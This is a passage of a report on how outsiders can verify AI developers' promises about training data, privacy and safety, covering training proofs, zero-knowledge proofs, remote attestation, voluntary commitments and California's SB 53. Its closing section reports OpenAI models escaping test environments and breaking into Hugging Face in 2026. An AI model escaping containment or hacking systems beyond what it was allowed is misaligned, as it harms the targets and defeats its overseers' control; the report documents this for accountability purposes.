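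In July 2026 the *Times*, the *Daily News* and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its own training datasets and hid this ability for two years, and that they learned of it only when OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco testified a second time. The motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), says the court ordered the second session because Monaco was unprepared for the first and OpenAI had obstructed it.

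OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. If the allegation is true, OpenAI misled well-funded opponents for two years about what its own search tools could do, even under court supervision. An assessor who accepted the same statement in an interview would have had even less chance of discovering the truth.

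The case also shows how long this kind of verification takes. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, almost three years after the *Times* sued.

A business customer could not easily follow the newspapers' example. Arbitration under Anthropic's terms might never produce a public ruling, and the customer would need some reason to suspect a breach before spending money on a claim. Authors could search pirate libraries' catalogues for their own titles, but no public catalogue lists the private chats in a training set. A canary is one of the few ways a customer can get evidence of a breach from outside, and a high ranking for the canary could justify asking an arbitrator or the FTC for access to the datasets.

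## Proving what a model was trained on and how user data is handled

A developer cannot use a canary to prove that it kept its promise not to train on customers' chats, because the canary's absence from the model's output is almost no evidence that the chats weren't used. The developer needs records that outsiders can test and that it could not have altered after a complaint. Researchers have worked out ways to produce such records during training, and Apple already uses secure chips to show which software its AI servers run. All these methods rely on evidence from the developer's own machines, so most of the design work goes into making that evidence hard to fake.

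### Hashes and Merkle trees

Both sides in the authors' case against Anthropic used hashes, short codes calculated from files, to identify books. A hash can also show whether a file has changed, because altering even one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish a dataset's hash without revealing the data. If it later shows the data to a verifier, the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether the data has changed. Cryptographers call a hash published this way a "commitment", which fixes what data the developer had at the time but is not a promise about conduct.

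Checking a single hash of a whole dataset requires the whole dataset. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. Eight documents take three rounds. To prove that a document is among the eight, the developer shows the document and three hashes, one for each round, which the verifier uses to recompute the root. For a billion documents, 30 hashes are enough. If the developer first sorts the documents by hash, it can also prove that a document is missing by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between.

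When authors sued Anthropic, the company produced a spreadsheet of which data had gone into which models and later took it back. If Anthropic had published a Merkle root of the list when training began, it could not have changed the list afterwards without anyone noticing. But a root shows only that a list existed, not that the developer trained on the listed data or that it used no other data.

### Re-running parts of a training run

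*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method, called proof-of-training-data, for checking whether a model was trained on the data its developer listed. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at regular intervals. The verifier trains one checkpoint on the data listed for the next segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic add up, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. A difference beyond that tolerance suggests that the developer used other data.

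Re-running all the segments would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false, each random check has probability 1 - f of landing on a true one, so n independent checks catch at least one false segment with probability 1 - (1 - f)^n. If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks catch the developer about 95% of the time, whether the run has 30,000 segments or three million.

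The chance of detection depends heavily on f, the fraction of segments that are false. If only 0.1% are false, the same 300 checks find one about 26% of the time. If the developer confines customers' chats to one segment in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. The developer must publish a root for the whole transcript before the verifier chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could repair the chosen segments before publishing the root.

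Sampling works only if the developer can't forge a transcript that passes. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, also re-ran stretches of training, but *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later found ways to construct passing records with less computation than honest training takes. A forger can start with the finished model and work backwards, choosing initial parameters or an order of data that leads to it. Choi and colleagues remove those choices by requiring the developer to compute both from a hash of the dataset. If the developer then alters a single document, both change completely.

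Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little enough compute for a verifier to apply it to every segment. A language model's loss on a piece of text drops straight after training on it and then drifts back up, so each checkpoint should show this drop for the segment listed just before it. They tried the test on a 124-million-parameter model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. By testing 1% of the text, they could detect fake checkpoints made by blending real ones, as well as segments where the developer had skipped some of the data. At that rate, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-running.

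*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. After each update, the system adds a small fingerprint of the model's parameters and a hash of the data to a signed chain of records. It also re-runs a random 1% of updates while training continues. On a model with two billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected when data was added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found could corrupt a model. A verifier can also search the records for a piece of text to learn whether the developer used it.

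The recording program is the weak point because it runs on the developer's own machines. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code and assume that the developer can't copy or alter it. That may be enough for their intended use, academics competing on a leaderboard, but a large AI company has more skilled engineers and more to gain. They also designed the system for verifiers who have at least the finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models without releasing them, so a customer couldn't carry out the check, though an assessor with confidential access might.

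Choi and colleagues' method also has a confidentiality problem, because the verifier receives the data, the code and the model. The verifier also needs hardware that can re-run part of the training. Checkpoints require a lot of storage, with each one taking up about 810 gigabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by publishing a single Merkle root for each pass through the data and keeping only the segments that the verifier draws. Reinforcement learning is harder to accommodate because the model produces the data during training, so the developer cannot fix its order in advance.

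No leading developer appears to have opened a commercial training run to checks of this kind.

### Data missing from the transcript

Even after re-running every segment, a verifier knows that the developer trained on the listed data but not whether it also trained on other data, which a customer wants to rule out.

A developer could slip extra data into a listed run. A verifier could detect it by re-running the training, but not with the memory test, which requires knowing which text to test. When Choi and colleagues mixed 5% computer code into one segment of ordinary web text, the resulting checkpoint differed measurably from one trained without the code. The parameters had also moved unusually far, which would help a verifier decide which segment to check. But a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect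 copyright violations. A few thousand customer chats would probably go undetected for the same reason.

A developer could more simply leave a whole training run off the list. It could train a copy of its model on customers' chats, have the copy write examples, and train the next model on those examples. The next model's training transcript would be accurate, and the examples would look like any other machine-written text.

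A verifier can search for unlisted runs by accounting for computing power. A data centre has a known number of chips, and each can do only so much work in a day. If the listed work explains 97% of that capacity, everything unlisted has to fit into the remaining 3%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having chips occasionally save a hash of the model parameters they hold in memory. The developer would then have to match each hash to a listed run. The paper estimates that this is one to five years away.

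Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes further and proposes a system to account for every job. Devices on the network cables would hash all the traffic between machines. An inspector would later pick random samples, and the data centre's owner would have to explain them by re-running the work in a sealed environment. Cankaya designed the system for rival governments, so it includes guards, inspections and monitoring for hidden radio signals. To be acceptable, it would probably have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

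Checking only a data centre's total computation is a much better way to detect a secret large model than to detect secret training on users' chats. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it further on 100 million tokens of customer chats would take about 2.4 × 10^20, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. No realistic audit of total capacity would detect that. To check a promise not to train on chats, the verifier would need something like Cankaya's record of individual jobs, which would still cover only the buildings the verifier knows about. Deletion is just as hard to prove because a copy could exist anywhere, which is why the FTC accepted a sworn statement from Everalbum.

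### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which the statement is that the developer trained a model correctly on a dataset it had already fixed by publishing a cryptographic code. Anyone can check the proof, and the developer doesn't have to show the data or the model to an assessor.

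To build such a proof, the developer rewrites the training computation as a very large set of equations whose solution includes every intermediate value the computer produced. The developer publishes a code that locks in this solution, then answers random questions from the verifier. A few questions are enough because the equations are converted into a claim that certain polynomials are identical, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the claim is false and the verifier tests it at a random point out of more than 10^70, the chance of hitting a point where the polynomials agree is negligible.

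Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Producing the proof takes most of the computation. The figures below come from that survey and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and settings.

| What the proof shows | Largest model reported | Time to produce the proof |
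|---|---|---|
| The developer carried out one training step of an image-recognition network correctly | 10.1 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| The developer carried out one step of fine-tuning correctly, changing only a small add-on to the model | 13 billion parameters | About 4 minutes |
| The developer followed the rules of differential privacy for one training example | 11.2 million parameters | Up to 8.5 seconds |
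| A finished model achieves a stated score on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take one graphics processor (GPU) about a month. Much of the overhead comes from the intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-parameter model, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only by handling the model layer by layer. AI chips are also built for quick, low-precision arithmetic, whereas most proofs need exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Existing systems therefore prove a rounded version of the computation, which differs slightly from what the chips did in training.

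None of these results comes close to proving the full training of a leading language model. The fine-tuning proofs still matter to customers because fine-tuning is one of the cheapest ways to misuse their chats. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a stated data policy, but warns that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". A developer could prove that a particular chat is missing from its dataset even if a lightly edited copy is present, because the copy would have a different hash. A proof about one run also doesn't reveal any runs the developer left unlisted.

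#### Proving a model's score

Liang and colleagues prove properties of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to a specific model. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss or another score on it. If the developer knew the text before committing, it could adjust the model to suit it. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted.

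This could help the law firm with a canary in its chats, which had no way to calculate the model's loss. The developer could prove the loss on each of the firm's 1,000 strings without handing over the model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take about a day and a half on one GPU, at 131 seconds a string. The canary's effect on the loss would still usually be too small to detect, and the firm would need separate evidence that the chat service used the same model as the proofs.

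Proving that a particular model produced a particular answer is getting faster. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens a second. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, Attestable, which handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. A developer could use such proofs to show customers that they are getting the model it tested.

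#### A plan for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes combining proofs with random sampling. The developer would publish Merkle roots for its data and initial model, then for intermediate results at every training step. Devices on the network would separately hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not invent a training run. An auditor would later pick a step and some of its values, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that those values were correct. If 1% of the values were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks would miss them all is about 10^-20, by the same formula as before.

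They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would pay for making the chips give identical results every time. The estimate is far below the 500,000-fold overhead they quote from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), mainly because the developer would no longer prove every operation.

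But nobody has built the system. In June 2026 the researchers thought a working version was about three years away and listed thirteen unsolved problems. Many of the strongest models use both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network processes each token, and the design does not yet cover either.

### Remote attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

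A company can support a no-training promise more directly by showing that it never keeps conversations. Nobody can train on a conversation that the server deleted when it sent its answer. The customer then needs to know what software the server is running, rather than have a list of every training run.

Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a remote computer is running by having the computer's chip sign a statement about it. It is usually used with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. The customer's device checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compares the hash with those of approved software.

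Apple has used remote attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for these servers and records its hashes in a public log, as Converge Digest explains. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's signed statement against the log. It sends the request only if the server's software is listed there, and it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.

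The log prevents Apple from quietly approving a special version of the software for one person's requests. Any version that phones accept has to be published, and researchers can download and study it without Apple's permission. Apple doesn't choose these researchers, although it does pay for reports of security flaws. Phones immediately reject software that fails the check, whereas a bad assessment under an FTC order has no immediate consequence.

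In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on equipment that Apple neither owns nor operates (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). The new servers use secure chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes extra precautions, including a permanent ledger of every machine in the service. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, at least two chips from different companies must attest to the software. Apple said it would phase in the protections over the summer. According to Google Cloud, the two companies also made the software that manages the machines open source so that outsiders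 can inspect it.

#### What users still have to trust

Remote attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher found a security flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute in 2026 and received $150,000 for it. A phone checking the log would have accepted the faulty software because Apple had approved it. The design relies on people reading the published code to find such flaws, and the payment suggests that Apple knows this.

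Users also have to trust the chipmakers. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure chips, some of which require physical access to exploit. Those are a particular concern here because the company whose promise is being checked may hold the machine. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would ever rely on each other's chips. A business customer in the United States has less reason to suspect Nvidia or Intel of helping a developer cheat, and Apple's strictest checks would be defeated only if two independent chipmakers failed at once.

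Finally, the machines must be set up correctly before their chips sign anything. Apple hires an auditor to examine its controls over this process and publishes the result as a SOC 3 report, a public version of the kind of SOC 2 attestation that OpenAI holds. Even the most advanced working system therefore depends on an ordinary audit, though a much narrower one than PwC's audit of Facebook.

### Private inference at AI developers

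Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The delay from running it on secure chips is no longer much of an obstacle. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran models on an Nvidia H100 in its secure mode, with messages decrypted only inside the sealed environment. This added negligible delay for a model with 32 billion parameters.

AI developers have moved more slowly than Apple. In 2025, Anthropic published a design for confidential inference with Irregular, the firm that later built the misconfigured hacking tests. The design would protect the customer's data and Anthropic's model from the cloud company that runs the servers. Irregular says remote attestation would let each party confirm what the software does with that party's secrets. Anthropic doesn't appear to offer ordinary Claude customers a way to run that check themselves.

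OpenAI has mostly made promises. While fighting the newspapers' demand for 20 million chats, it said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI could not read them, as quoted in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. In August 2026 it told enterprise customers that it would not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. This is a stronger commitment than a promise not to train on the data, since training would require storing it. But without remote attestation, customers cannot verify that OpenAI is honoring the commitment.

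Google's Private AI Compute, launched in 2025, uses secure chips, but *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that outsiders can't easily verify its guarantees and offers an open design that runs on widely available hardware. *Private AI*, by Sun and Guzzo (2026) at TikTok, presents a system in which the hardware signs a report for the user. A signed report is of limited use if nobody outside the company can examine the software it refers to, so publishing the code is as important as using a secure chip.

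Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because they promise to watch for people using their models to plan attacks or commit fraud, and they can't investigate conversations they never see. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that the conflict between monitoring and privacy is smaller than it looks, because secure hardware can run safety checks while limiting who sees the data. Customers would then need to know what those checks send out. A program that forwards suspicious chats to staff lets those chats leave the sealed environment, so an outsider would need to inspect that program as carefully as the rest of the system.

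### Safety tests inside secure hardware

The same chips can help verify safety commitments. A developer doesn't want to give an outside tester its model, and the tester doesn't want to give the developer its questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the model and the questions inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can open.

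The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The developer then sends its encrypted model to the sealed machine, the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program, and the machine runs the test. It publishes only the score and a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, questions and program. When a customer later uses the model on a similar machine, the chip can confirm that the model's hash matches the published one, so the developer can't secretly test a cautious model and sell a different one.

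Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using a compressed Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without it, and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Doing without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the sealed environment roughly doubled it again. The researchers thought a version with secure GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost, and it might fall further, judging by the results of Biderman and colleagues.

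The compressed model was also less accurate, answering 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. An audit of a compressed model may therefore mismeasure what the full model can do, which would be serious in a test for dangerous abilities. The prototype can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike.

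The method suits tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. It would be much harder to use for the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, in which a model works for hours across a simulated network and people have to interpret what it did. The sealed machine also confirms only that the agreed test took place, so the chip would still sign a misleadingly high score if the auditor and the regulator chose easy questions.

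Everyone has to trust the chipmaker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several companies' chips so that readers can decide which signature to believe. The developer may not like this, because a flaw in any one of those chips could expose its model.

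## Checking safety promises against published documents

A chip can sign the result of an agreed test, but most safety promises don't come with a test. An outsider can still compare what a company said it would do with what it later published. This takes little effort and requires no one's permission, but it covers only what the company discloses.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and to limit access to a model's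 weights, or parameters, to staff who need it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the July announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The words "within scope" determine which models need a report. The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model without owing a report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the company's own best. That closed one gap, but a company still owed no report for a cheaper, less powerful model that millions of people might use.

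The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments. Congress has not passed a law to replace them, though several states have. The wording leaves open whether a state law would end a promise made to the White House, so a company could argue either way.

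The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases where they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set in their own frameworks. They agreed to explain how outsiders take part in the process, "if at all".

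The Seoul commitments have no expiry date and no enforcement body. Governments have also lost interest in them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI, observes that later summits turned from safety towards investment and adoption.

At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute knew this because it was waiting for the models, but outsiders could not have learned it from the public documents.

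### Scoring sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen signatories against the 2023 text of the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

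The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none satisfied all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, which limits the average across all sixteen to about 21%.

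A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

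High scores need as much caution. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it, and had little choice because the commitment was only to "protecting children" and set no standard.

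The scores therefore measure how well companies document their efforts. PwC's reports on Facebook had a similar weakness, since a written policy could count as evidence that a control worked. But Wang and colleagues published their reasons and sources for every score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the results.

Other scorecards use different evidence. *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories in 2024 and got replies from six. This let companies describe unpublished work, but the magazine had to rely on their word. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power and models, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. No company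 got better than a C+ in its December 2025 edition. The experts judge whether practices are good enough, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. These results can't be combined into a single ranking, and only Wang and colleagues tested compliance with the White House text.

### A model released before its report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model. Within a week, anyone with the free Gemini app could use it. Google did not publish the model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days after the release.

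Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's institute, had examined the model.

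Anyone could establish the delay from two public dates. It is harder to determine whether the delay broke a promise, because the White House text required a report for each significant release but set no deadline. Google could argue that a late report still met the requirement. The defence that the release was experimental is weaker, because the company chose that label and applied it to a product open to the general public. The lack of a deadline mattered because a customer deciding in the first three weeks whether to rely on the model had no safety report to read.

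### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share of compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it disbanded the team to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

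Outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise, even though it specified a percentage and a period, because they didn't know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 or how much the team used. The period also runs until July 2027, so the company could say that it still has time. The evidence of a breach came from people who had worked there. A verifier would have needed the company's chip contracts and its records of which teams used the chips, but the promise gave nobody the right to see either.

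### The version in force on the day

Both disputes concerned promises that stayed the same. When a safety framework changes, a verifier who checks against the wrong version can falsely accuse a company of a breach or miss a real one.

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier of AI capability. It replaced its Preparedness Framework the next day and released o3, a stronger model, on 16 April. The old framework listed persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, among the severe risks that OpenAI tracked. The new one did not, and OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its other rules. To check whether OpenAI had assessed persuasion as its framework required, a verifier would have to apply the old text to GPT-4.1 and the new text to o3.

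The new framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly disclosing the change. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals don't act similarly. But a verifier checking OpenAI's compliance then also had to know what its competitors had released.

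A framework's wording can cause a dispute even when it hasn't changed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model could. Outsiders could not tell from the framework what OpenAI had meant. By then California had made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so the disagreement had legal consequences.

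### Laws that turn promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" make the company's own policy enforceable. The attorney general does not have to prove that the policy was reasonable, which was the difficulty with the FTC's early orders. But the company still writes the policy and can keep it vague.

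The full duties of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law also addresses the two problems that had made earlier promises hard to check. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so the public may be reading an outdated version for up to a month.

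Developers could use Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a legal defence. Under the law, sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company would struggle to argue this about a model in a free app, but might succeed with a trial involving a few thousand users.

Since the start of 2026, a second California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. A high-level summary can satisfy the law, so a customer will not find out whether a particular chat was used. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

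New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act applies to more models and more kinds of harm than any of these state laws. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. They must publish a summary of their training data on an official form, which includes a question about whether they trained on users' interactions with their models. None of the other laws comes as close to requiring developers to say publicly whether they kept a promise not to train on customers' chats, and the EU's AI Office can investigate whether the answer is true.

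| Law | What the developer must publish | Who may check | Largest fine | Whistleblowers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | Protects staff who work on critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Nobody named in the law | None of its own | No specific protection | In force since January 2026 |
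| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Attorney general; a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No specific protection | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower law applies | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

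A company just above California's revenue threshold would risk a fine of about 0.2% of its annual revenue for each violation of SB 53, compared with at least 3% in Europe. The Californian fine would be trivial for the largest developers.

Most of these laws also leave the checking to officials. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE required developers to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law. A developer now only has to disclose whether it used one. Illinois has approved SB 315, which requires outside review. In Europe, the Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the code of practice expects it for the riskiest models in some circumstances. Otherwise, each company decides what internal access to give reviewers.

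*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the law leaves them to design and disclose their safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims. At present, companies disclose much more than California can test. Ziosi warns that the state still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

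#### Who can report a breach from inside

Whistleblowers matter more under such laws because only staff may be able to tell that a statement in a published framework is false. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or federal regulators about a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law.

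Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects and weakened the safeguards. A safety manager who discovers that a required test never took place is covered, but an engineer in another department who discovers this may not be, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the attorney general must also publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports, which should eventually show whether staff are using the new channel.

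### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody had been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the state should have adopted his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

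OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it proposed that California strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but would burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. OpenAI had also cited the burden on smaller companies when it opposed state rules.

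On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares the company's public assurances with its conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that models had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A coalition of states had made a similar point in August, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was in fact secure or isolated.

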